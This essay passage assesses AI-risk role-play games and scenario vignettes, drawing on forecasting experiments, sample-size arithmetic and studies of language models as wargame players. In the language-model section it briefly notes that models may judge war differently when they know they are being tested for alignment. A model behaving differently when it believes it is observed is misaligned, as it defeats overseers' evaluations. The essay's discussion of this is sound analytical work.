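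Players may also say what they think the organiser wants to hear. The Harvard audience answered the second survey just after listening to Soares, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk. Anonymous answers reduce this pressure but do not remove it. The pressure could be stronger in a game, because a dozen people have spent the afternoon with a facilitator who clearly cares about the subject, and they may want to be kind. To reduce it further, an independent researcher could collect the answers and include questions where players cannot easily guess which answer the organiser wants, such as whether export controls on chips make war more likely.

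None of these studies followed people for long. World Climate players completed their second survey between a few minutes and several days after the session, and they reported what they intended to do, not what they later did. If a 10-point rise halved each month, about one point would remain after three months. A temporary change can still matter if someone acts on it before it fades, for example by applying for a job in AI policy the following week.

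### More worried or more accurate

Even a lasting change in belief may be a mistake. A game that ends in catastrophe and one that ends in prosperity could move the same players' beliefs by 10 points in opposite directions, and the organisers of each could report that players had learned a great deal.

For some questions, researchers can check whether players' understanding has improved. In *“GenAI Defaults to Bias!” Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025), 30 adults in groups of three played a party game about AI image generators. Before and after the game, the researchers graded each player's understanding of how the generators behave as accurate (1), unclear (0) or flawed (−1). A player who goes from a mistaken belief to no opinion gains one point, and a player who goes from a correct belief to a mistaken one loses two.

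Players could also forecast events that will either happen or not within a year, since nobody can grade their estimates of the chance of extinction in this way. Suppose a game persuades someone to raise the probability of an American–Chinese agreement on AI testing from 30% to 50%. If the agreement comes, the player's Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.25. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25. Averaging across many players and questions would show whether the game had made people's forecasts more accurate or just made people quicker to expect dramatic events.

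Some AI games might do well on such a test. Todd found that almost everyone underestimated AI progress, so a game with a sped-up timeline, such as Intelligence Rising, would probably have improved players' forecasts of AI's abilities. It could still have made their forecasts of China's decisions worse, so a trial should score the two kinds of forecast separately.

A survey of players should also measure uncertainty. The Intelligence Rising facilitators believe their players become humbler about the future. At Harvard, people became more confident, with the average rising from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those with little prior knowledge. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but it could equally mean that newcomers feel well informed after hearing one persuasive speaker. The survey could ask each player for a range of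 years in which human-level AI might arrive. Someone who answers 2031 to 2034 before a game and 2028 to 2045 afterwards has learned the humility the facilitators describe, even if their best guess is the same.

### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose researchers want to know whether a game raises people's estimate of the risk from AI by 10 percentage points more than a talk does. They randomly assign people to one or the other. Estimates of this risk vary a lot, so assume a standard deviation of 25 points. By the usual standards, the researchers would accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The number of people they need in each group is

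2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 10² = 98

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two percentages.

That sample would be enough if the answers were independent, but ten people in the same game see the same war and hear the same facilitator. If the correlation between the answers of two players in the same game is 0.2, the researchers have to multiply the sample by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, which gives about 275 people, or 28 games. They also need 28 talks with discussion in groups of ten, because people in those groups will influence one another too.

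The total is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the plan | Sessions needed per group |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| The true difference is 6 points | 77 |
| Only 42% of answers are usable, as in World Climate | 39 |
| The correlation within a game is 0.05 | 15 |
| Researchers adjust for each person's first answer | 14 |

The last row assumes that people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.7, and that the correlation within games stays at 0.2 after adjusting for the first answer. Adjusting this way would halve the work and require only a short survey at the start. The third row accounts only for having fewer replies. If the people who disliked the session are the ones who don't reply, the results will be biased, and running more games won't correct that.

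Data from Intelligence Rising's unpublished surveys could replace some of these guesses. Even without a comparison group, the surveys should show how much players' answers vary and how much people in the same game agree, both of which someone planning a trial needs to know.

The choice of comparison group matters as much as the size of the study. If people in the second group each read a scenario alone at home, they don't influence one another, so about 19 games and 190 readers would be enough. But a difference between the groups could then come from spending an afternoon with other people rather than from playing roles. Comparing the game with a talk and group discussion that cover the same facts and last as long would be a fairer test of role-play. A third group could play a role-play game about something else, as in Muradova and Beauvais's experiment. All the groups should answer the questions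 again after three months.

A trial of this size is feasible. Technology Strategy Roleplay ran about 20 games in the 18 months to April 2024, so 28 would take it about two years at that pace. Its income was £306,497 in the year to April 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Technology Strategy Roleplay*. RAND has run hundreds of sessions, but its players were officials, and it might struggle to assign them to a lecture instead of a game.

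Organisers who can't run a full trial could start with a waiting list. If twenty groups ask for a game, the organisers could draw lots to choose ten to play in the spring and ten in the autumn, then survey all twenty in the summer. The survey would show whether players' views still differed a few months later from those of similar people who hadn't played yet, though it wouldn't separate the effect of role-play from that of a talk.

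The dice make an even easier experiment possible. When two teams in different games deploy an AI with the same chance of being safe, the outcome depends only on the roll. If players whose world ended finish much more worried than players whose world survived, the roll has changed their beliefs about AI, and the facilitator should tell them so before they go home.

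## Whether role-play predicts what people will decide

If a game convinces a player that China would break an AI treaty, the player has learned something only if the people playing China decide roughly as China would. Nobody can check that for a treaty that doesn't exist. But Kesten Green, a New Zealand forecasting researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School have tested role-play on strikes, takeovers and a near-war over a river, and it predicted the decisions surprisingly well.

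*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) opens with an example from New Zealand, which split its state electricity generator into three in 1999. A competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies to see how the new market would behave. The executives disregarded the results because they conflicted so sharply with their own beliefs. One of Contact's managers later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

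Green then compared three ways of predicting decisions in six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Everyone received the same description of a conflict and list of three to six possible decisions, and a forecast was correct if it matched what had really happened. Some people, mostly students, read the material and predicted the decision. Others, also mostly students, each took one role and acted out the dispute in a group until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green also emailed 558 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, and 21 sent predictions.

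The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided judges 28%, compared with 27% for guessing. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped one of the six conflicts and added three.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
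| American football players and team owners divide revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A phone company tries to buy a smaller one | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers decide whether to buy new steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria prepare for war over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
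| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

Few people would have predicted this result. Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate the methods would be, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for student role-players.

The 62% comes from 105 role-plays of eight conflicts. The sample size is effectively eight, because ten groups acting out the same strike don't test the method independently. The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen once in 256 (2⁸) tries if the methods were equally good.

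### A nurses' strike in a lecture theatre

The nurses in the last conflict went on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had already given to intensive care nurses and junior doctors. A government agency appointed a mediator. The negotiators on both sides helped Green with his research, and the nurses' chief negotiator considered his description fair and accurate.

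Each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, all wearing badges with their characters' names. Green asked most of the players beforehand which side they tended to identify with in a pay dispute and assigned their roles accordingly. The two sides arranged their own meetings. If they hadn't agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. Of the 22 groups, 18 chose the compromise that the real negotiators had reached.

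Two of these groups were made up of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. They argued for 90 minutes and were still deadlocked when Green stopped them. Both groups then said the dispute would have ended in a compromise. That counts as a correct role-play forecast under Green's rules, although it is partly the ordinary judgement of people who had just acted out the dispute.

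Role-play predictions of the strike's outcome were right 82% of the time, but 64% of the unaided judges were also right. A compromise isn't hard to guess when there is a strike, a mediator and three options. Role-play added much more in the supermarket case, where the real decision was a long-term commitment but most of the game theorists expected a short trial.

The best forecasts came from running a conflict several times and taking the most common result. The most common answer was right in seven of the eight conflicts for the role-players and in three for the game theorists. The role-players got the artists' protest wrong. The government gave in to the artists' demands, but most groups settled on a similar though not identical outcome, and a hundred more groups would probably have done the same.

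Role-play can also give a useful warning when its most likely outcome is wrong. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, describes a royalty negotiation between a forecasting institute and the publisher of its journal. Unaided judges put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12%, while role-plays implied 42%, which is high enough to be worth preparing for. An agreement was the most likely outcome under both methods, but the parties cancelled. The role-plays' Brier score was better than the judges' (0.34 against 0.77).

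### Imagining the other side

Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested whether role-players did better just because they had thought about each party's interests. They asked people to forecast decisions in nine conflicts by imagining themselves in the other parties' positions, without acting anything out. The 103 second-year students were right 33% of the time, and the 27 naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31% of the time. Guessing would have scored 28%, and with about 100 forecasts from each group, gaps of that size often arise by chance. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts scored 60%.

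This is probably because an imagined opponent is too cooperative. Someone thinking alone about the nurses' strike can decide what management should offer and then decide that the nurses accept it. In a group, the person playing the nurses' negotiator can refuse, so management has to make a different offer, and neither side knows the outcome beforehand.

Green and Armstrong's results suggest that exercises in which everyone is on the same side are a poor way to predict what other sides will do. When the American committee in one of RAND's Day After AGI sessions discusses how China would react, its members are only role-thinking about China and will probably do little better than guess. The same applies to an author who works out alone how Beijing would answer an ultimatum. The AI 2027 team sensibly drew on tabletop exercises as well.

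But having an opponent may not fully explain why role-play predicts decisions. In a conflict that Green later dropped, the manufacturer of a drug called Panalba had to choose between its own interests and its customers'. All the players were members of the company's board, and nobody played the customers. The role-players still matched the real board's decision 76% of the time, compared with 34% for unaided judges. The board members had to persuade each other, so role-play may work because people have to reach a decision together, whether or not they are opponents. Researchers could check by having five people discuss the nurses' strike for an hour as themselves. If they also got to 82%, the roles would be unnecessary.

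### What the critics said

The journal published the 2002 study with several commentaries. The most favourable was by Armstrong, who was not neutral. Most of the data on four of the six conflicts came from earlier work by him and his colleagues. He had also told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong is open about this, and he suggested that someone who believes in game theory should repeat the study.

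Armstrong was the first to leave out Panalba, on the grounds that it involved no interaction between the parties. It was also the only conflict in which the game theorists did best, with 84%. Putting it back into the 2005 table raises their average to 37%, above the unaided judges' 31%. The role-players' average rises only from 62% to 63%, so the case for role-play doesn't depend on leaving Panalba out.

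Two commentaries, by Erev and colleagues and by Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. In response, Green looked up which kinds game theorists had tried to predict, and chose the pay-grade dispute, the phone takeover and the Euphrates crisis to match. The game theorists did do better on these three, scoring 39% compared with 26% on the older five, but the role-players scored 63%. Green concedes that he can't show his eight conflicts are representative, and that the game theorists may not have built any formal models. When five economics students rated how far the experts' explanations in the first study applied game theory, the average was 2.2 out of 10.

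The results may also depend on who decides what counts as correct. In six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list of options after the real dispute was over. In the pay-grade case, Green admits that two or perhaps three of the four options were at least partly accurate. He therefore asked five people to rate every option from 0 to 10 for its usefulness as a forecast. The role-players' choices averaged 6.6, the game theorists' 4.3 and random choices 4.1. These ratings address the scoring problem well, but they don't help a forecaster who has to write the list in advance, because the real outcome may not be on it. If there is a 30% chance that it isn't, a method that is right 62% of the time when the outcome is listed would be right only about 43% of the time overall.

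Students guessing alone are also a weak comparison for role-play, although experts did little better than novices in Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, which compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), provides a stronger comparison. Experts who made disciplined use of analogies with other conflicts were right 45% of the time. Against this method, role-play's lead falls from 31 points to 17, and using analogies takes far fewer people. None of these studies tested forecasters with a proven record, who would be the obvious comparison now.

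The 2016 blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* summarises two further objections. Bolton argued that designing a good role-play already requires game theory, which may be true but is no reason to doubt the forecasts. Wright suggested that people have useful personal experience of conflict but see its relevance only during a role-play. He wanted to know whether people who had acted out part of a dispute could then predict the rest by themselves, which would make the method much quicker.

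Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that none of the objections threatened his conclusion, and he too invited advocates of game theory to replicate the work. The studies of 2005 and 2011 extended it to new conflicts with similar results, but Green and Armstrong ran them, and both expected role-play to do better.

### From a pay dispute to an AI race

Avin and colleagues cite this research as evidence that role-play can forecast better than unaided judgement in certain situations. They are right, but players in an AI game have a much harder task. Green's groups made one decision, based on a true account of a dispute that was about to end. Players in an AI game make a series of decisions over years of simulated time, and the facilitator supplies the technology.

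Suppose each turn of a game depends on one big decision, and the players get each one right 62% of the time. The chance that they get four in a row right is 0.62⁴, or 15%. That is far better than the 0.6% chance from guessing at Green's average rate of 28%, but the story would still include at least one wrong decision about six times out of seven. The 15% figure is also generous, because it assumes that the facilitator is always right about the technology.

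Single decisions within an AI game, such as the committee's choice in AI 2027 about whether to stop using Agent-4, are closer to what Green tested. A few people with different interests must decide without much delay. The steel company is probably the most similar of Green's cases, since its managers were also competing for resources and status. Role-players predicted the outcome of that case correctly 59% of the time, compared with 35% for unaided judges.

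The Euphrates crisis resembles a late negotiation between Washington and Beijing. In 1975, Syria had dammed the river and was filling the reservoir, Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam, and Saudi Arabia called the two sides together. In nine of the ten student role-plays, Syria released more water, as it did in reality. Students have little in common with military dictators, so this result is mildly reassuring for anyone who doubts that Westerners can play the Chinese government. But it is only one case, and half of the people who predicted the outcome without role-play also got it right.

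In the Panalba role-play, students acting as a company's board had to decide about a risky product, and they put the company first, as the real directors did. This gives some reason to think that real executives might deploy risky AI as readily as the teams in Intelligence Rising did. But the Panalba players, unlike those teams, had no dice or victory conditions pushing them towards that choice.

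Other parts of an AI game have no counterpart in these experiments. Acting out a meeting can't show whether an AI is misaligned or how quickly a technology will arrive. People also find it much harder to play a superintelligence than an underpaid nurse.

AI game designers could copy Green's method more closely. They could choose one decision that a real company or government will face within a year, write a neutral description and a list of options, and give both to ten separate groups for an hour each. Green estimated that a description takes about a week to write, and that ten forecasts from student groups then cost as much as ten hours of an expert's time. After a year, the designers could score the forecasts against the actual decision. Twenty such tests would be better evidence of whether role-play about AI predicts real decisions than another hundred open-ended games.

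### Language models as players

Language models could make games even easier to repeat, if they decide as people do. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three of OpenAI's models. The scenario was set in 2026 near the Taiwan Strait, where an American carrier group met many small Chinese militia vessels. The teams advised the president in two moves, with 21 possible actions in all. Between the moves, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

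For each team, a single model wrote a dialogue between six imaginary players and then gave their decision. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means there was no statistically significant difference in how often they chose an action, but with only 48 human teams, real differences could have gone undetected. The more capable models matched the experts less well. Some of the mismatches were important, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for targeting.

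The models were poor at playing particular people. Lamparth and colleagues found that the imaginary players hardly disagreed, and that it made no significant difference if they were all pacifists or all "aggressive sociopaths". That would ruin a game about AI, where the hawk and the dove on a committee are supposed to pull in different directions. Instructions could also have odd effects. The president's priorities included avoiding an escalating crisis, yet GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included them. (The first priority was to protect American lives, which may be why.)

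These models are long out of date, and newer ones may well argue more convincingly. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier models into simulated nuclear crises, and its subtitle describes their "sophisticated reasoning". But a model that reasons better than a minister who is tired may be worse at predicting the minister's decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examines legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in models' military decisions. Regional bias would be a particular problem in a game between America and China, because the same model would be playing both sides.

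The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) points to a further difficulty. A crisis game looks a lot like a safety test, so if models change their judgements about war when they are being tested, a thousand automated sessions might record only how a model behaves during a test.

Agreement with human players is also the wrong standard for judging a forecast. Lamparth and colleagues' crisis was fictional, so nobody knows whether the experts chose what a real president would have chosen. A model could match their choices perfectly and still be wrong about the president's. Green's eight conflicts have known outcomes, but he published them years ago, so a model may have learned them in training. A sound test would have people and models act out the same disputes before they are resolved.

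## Whether imagining a scenario improves or distorts judgement

Acting out a dispute seems to help people predict how it will end. But most people come across AI scenarios by reading or writing them, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Scenario planners claim that imagining several futures makes people less sure of any one of them, and experiments support both claims.

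### An invasion of Poland

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations.

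The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating. The two averages can't both be right, because any future with both an invasion and a suspension includes a suspension. Rating a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

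The forecasters also put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this gap was smaller because anyone who thinks of a large fall in consumption will think of high prices anyway. An explanation raises estimates most when it is plausible and the reader would not have thought of it. They found the same with motives. In one study, 23% of students ranked it more likely that a smuggler under police investigation had "killed one of his employees" than that he was a drug addict. The share rose to 50% when the reason "to prevent him from talking to the police" was added, which is the kind of detail that fills a good vignette.

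The forecasters in Istanbul can reasonably be defended. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted himself. Those who read only about a suspension may have overlooked Poland as a possible cause, while the others read about it and sensibly raised their estimates. If so, the longer version improved judgement, and the group with the shorter one erred by failing to imagine how a suspension could happen.

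That defence fails when the same person answers both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it the higher number. The error rate fell to 31% when students also estimated the share of men over 55, to 25% when they gave numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. People understand that part of a group can't be larger than the whole, but a causal link between two events can distract them from this rule.

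Tversky and Kahneman thought a scenario could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but that it was a poor way to estimate a probability. Besides the conjunction fallacy, they worried that stories lead people to favour outcomes with a single likely path over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a treaty that could fail in fourteen independent ways, each with a 5% chance, is slightly more likely to fail than to survive, even though none of the fourteen would make a convincing story alone.

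### Treating a story as true

Imagining an event can make people think it is more likely, but the effect is inconsistent. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 students imagine the result of the upcoming American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record.

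Carroll's explanation was that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can picture it. That suggests that trying to picture an event should make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues found that people who had difficulty imagining an illness came to think they were less likely to catch it.

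*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed this research and proposed a broader mechanism. People imagine an event by temporarily assuming that it happens, then checking how well it fits what they know. Someone who imagines China invading Taiwan in 2028 will remember the military exercises and the quarrel over chips, and is less likely to remember the years when similar exercises led to nothing. Although the assumption is meant to be temporary, this one-sided evidence is still in mind when they estimate the event's probability.

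On this account, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. That would explain why imagining and explaining the result affected Carroll's students no more than imagining it alone. The effect may not require deliberate effort. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) propose that people overestimate an outcome when a question merely states it along with a condition, such as whether oil will pass $85 a barrel if Iran stops exporting. Every step in a vignette is a prediction of this kind. An author who rates ten steps at 80% each when they deserve 70% makes the whole story look almost four times as likely as it is.

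### Probabilities that add up to 158%

Consultants sell scenario exercises on the basis that considering many futures instead of one should improve judgement. Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist who collected experts' forecasts for almost twenty years, tested this idea and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His experts considered what would happen to Japan's economy and, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, whether Canada would break up.

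When the experts answered the simple question about Canada, their probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should. Tetlock then split the question into many branches, which, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony. The probabilities the experts gave these branches added up to 158% on average. Econlib (2006) quotes Tetlock's explanation that as the stories grow more specific, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

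Tetlock called experts "hedgehogs" if they fitted everything into one big theory and "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. Foxes usually forecast better, but they had the worst totals here, with probabilities that added up to 209% on Canada. Hedgehogs dismissed the odd scenarios, so their forecasts suffered less.

A made-up example shows how the error arises and how far arithmetic can correct it. Suppose an expert is forecasting relations between America and China over AI in 2032, and gives a 10% chance of war, 20% of a treaty and 70% of neither. She then divides war into three routes, one starting with a blockade, one with a cyberattack and one with a collision at sea. She gives them 12%, 10% and 10%, none of which looks excessive. She does the same for the other two outcomes.

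| Outcome | First estimate | Total after considering each route | Scaled to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 10% | 32% | 20% |
| Treaty | 20% | 48% | 30% |
| Neither | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **160%** | **100%** |

Dividing each figure by 1.6 makes the estimates logically possible again and removes more than half of the increase for war. But her estimate for war is still twice what it was at the start, and the extra probability has come from the outcome in which neither a war nor a treaty happens. If neither happens, the Brier score for her war forecast worsens from 0.01 to 0.10 after the exercise, and scaling lowers it only to 0.04. The score for her "neither" forecast worsens from 0.09 at the start to 0.25 after scaling.

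When Tetlock's experts learned of their error, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the proportions from the exercise, according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins reports that after this adjustment the foxes were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs.

The expert could instead fix the chance of war at 10% and divide it among the three routes. Her probabilities for all outcomes would then still add up to 100%, but if 10% was too low because she had forgotten about blockades, she could never discover the mistake. A sensible compromise is to let her raise the figure only if she can name the route she had missed and say which other outcome has become less likely.

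Tetlock's evidence on accuracy is limited. Canada did not break up, so any exercise that raised the experts' estimates of the probability of a break-up would look like a mistake. But in 1995 Quebec voted to stay by a margin of only about one percentage point. With a slightly different result, the same exercise might have looked like an excellent way to prepare people for surprises.

Breaking an outcome into routes can also have the opposite effect. In thirteen experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people who learned the probabilities of the routes to an outcome thought the outcome less likely. Each route is less probable than the outcome, and people seem to lower their overall estimate in response to the small numbers. Tetlock's experts had to estimate each story's probability themselves, which may be why their overall estimates went up. Someone who publishes five routes to an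 AI disaster at 2% each might therefore leave readers too calm about the 10% total.

### Evidence that scenarios help

Schoemaker's 1993 study, among the most cited on scenario planning, looked at ranges instead of single probabilities. MBA students chose a strategic issue they knew and estimated quantities such as profit margin or market share, giving a range for each. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. For example, a manager who had been sure that next year's market share would be between 10% and 14% might now allow for 7% to 16%. Wider ranges are usually an improvement, because people tend to be overconfident.

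Schoemaker argues that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. A detailed story about a new competitor makes that future seem more likely than it should, which offsets a manager's overconfidence that nothing will change. If he is right, the benefit of scenarios and the distortion in Istanbul have the same cause. Whether a scenario helps would then depend on whether the person began by underestimating or overestimating the likelihood of the future it describes.

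A 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek had the opposite result to Schoemaker's. Psychology undergraduates made forecasts reaching decades ahead, on subjects such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. The experiment was better designed than Schoemaker's, which had no control group, but the students were also forecasting less familiar subjects. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that either difference could explain the contradiction.

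Meissner and Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning made students less prone to framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The students also rated their own decisions as better. The framing result is more convincing, because researchers can observe whether a choice changes with the wording, while people who have just spent hours on an exercise have a motive to think it helped.

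There is little evidence that scenario planning makes organisations more successful. One field study linked it to faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that thriving companies may be more likely to pay for scenarios.

### One scenario or several

Part of the disagreement comes from how many futures people consider. In a 1982 experiment by Anderson, people saw invented data on whether firefighters who liked taking risks did better at their jobs. Those who wrote an explanation for one answer believed it more than people who wrote nothing, even after learning that the data were fictional. Also explaining the opposite answer greatly reduced this bias but did not eliminate it. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, note that explaining both possibilities before seeing any data worked just as well.

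Phadnis and colleagues tested this in day-long workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose roads, railways and ports for the next thirty years. The participants were experts, including company owners, transport executives and government planners. Within each type of organisation, the researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. The experts studied their scenario in a group, watched a video about it and voted with poker chips on which investments would be useful.

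After a morning with one scenario, the experts in one of the workshops had changed 71% of their judgements. When they changed their minds about investments that were useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% for investments in general. For investments that were wasteful in the scenario, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% for investments in general. The experts' advice moved towards their scenarios even though these had been assigned at random and the questionnaire asked what the agency should do, not what would suit the scenario.

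Some of this shift was probably legitimate, because the discussion may have revealed uses for a port that nobody had considered. The experts had also just voted in public, and few people like to contradict their own vote. Still, the shift is a clear warning about planning from a single scenario, especially since these were experienced people who knew the agency would use their answers.

In the afternoon, the groups compared all the scenarios. Contrary to both earlier studies, this barely changed the experts' average confidence, which was 81.1% before and 81.4% after, although they had changed most of their individual judgements.

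Imagining more scenarios does not always make people think more. Litchfield and Fan asked people to explain why employees at a chain of burger restaurants kept stealing food. Coming up with several explanations made people more willing to wait and look for information, but it could also make them feel that they had enough good explanations and needed no more data. A committee with four polished scenarios might likewise conclude that it has considered enough possible futures.

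### Probabilities or plans

Scenarios look more useful when people have to choose a plan than when they have to estimate a probability. In the third workshop run by Phadnis and colleagues, 27 experts recommended how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The options ranged from building specific projects to setting aside money and deciding later. Before seeing any scenarios, the experts chose the least flexible option 65% of the time. After comparing several scenarios, they chose it 50% of the time, and their use of the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%.

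A planner can make this change without knowing how likely any scenario is. They only need to see that a new port would be wasted in two of the four futures. Overrating an unlikely future also does less harm here, since the result may be an unnecessary option to expand a railway rather than a false belief about trade.

Still, the study did not show that the flexible plans were better. Finding that out would take decades, and setting money aside has its own drawbacks if the roads are already crumbling. The study had no control group, and its 351 recommendations came from only 27 people. The statistical tests treated those recommendations as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

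### Novices or experts

Expertise gives little protection against this distortion. The professional forecasters in Istanbul made the same mistake as 245 Canadian students, who gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that killed more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America but a 3.1% chance to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood, even though the first event includes the second. In Tetlock's exercises, imagining a scenario raised its perceived likelihood more among specialists than among other educated people, and more when the scenario involved change. Specialists may be more susceptible because they can supply more convincing detail.

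People are less easily swayed by a scenario when they already feel certain. In the same workshop where experts changed 71% of their judgements after one scenario, they changed only 37% of those they had felt certain about. A scenario may therefore be least likely to change the minds of overconfident people, and it risks misleading those who are more open-minded.

Training may help. In a later forecasting project that Tetlock co-led, participants received less than an hour of training a year, some in probabilistic reasoning and some in developing scenarios. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls this a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement. But the scenario training also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%, the rule that Tetlock's experts had broken, so the result supports combining scenarios with some arithmetic rather than using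 imagination alone.

### What this suggests for AI vignettes and games

None of these experiments used a scenario about advanced AI, so applying them to vignettes and games is an inference. It seems fairly safe for someone who has finished *AI 2027* and read nothing similar. That reader has spent an hour or more treating one detailed history as true, and will probably overestimate how likely its events are, especially those with clever explanations. *AI 2027* has two endings, but the second can correct this only for events after the story splits.

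Authors are probably at greater risk of distorted judgement than readers, since they spend months on the story and have to explain every step. They could reduce this risk by writing down a probability for each broad outcome before they start, then sketching an alternative history before they settle on the main one. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes scenarios and forecasts as having opposite drawbacks, which is a good reason to use both, provided the forecast comes first.

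Kokotajlo has found few good stories in which AI goes well, and the experiment on imagining diseases suggests that people who struggle to write one will come to think a good outcome less likely. Sometimes that is reasonable. If nobody can describe how inspectors would verify a treaty, the treaty may not work. But good outcomes may also depend on many small, boring successes that are hard to turn into a plot, and in that case struggling to write the story is little reason to think the outcome unlikely.

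In a game, no player can make the others follow a script, but each still sees only one version of events and has to act for hours as if it were real. A minister who has played once has seen a single war over Taiwan and none of the other paths that a facilitator sees in running forty games. Anderson's result suggests a simple remedy, which is for players to spend twenty minutes of the discussion afterwards explaining how the same opening might have ended differently.

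RAND's Day After AGI exercises are closer to the conditions in which scenarios seem to help, because players recommend measures instead of estimating probabilities. However, each session covers only one crisis, so its players are like the transport experts in the study by Phadnis and colleagues when they had considered only one scenario. The exercise would be closer to the later part of that study if the same officials went through three of RAND's scenarios and recommended only the measures they still wanted after the third.
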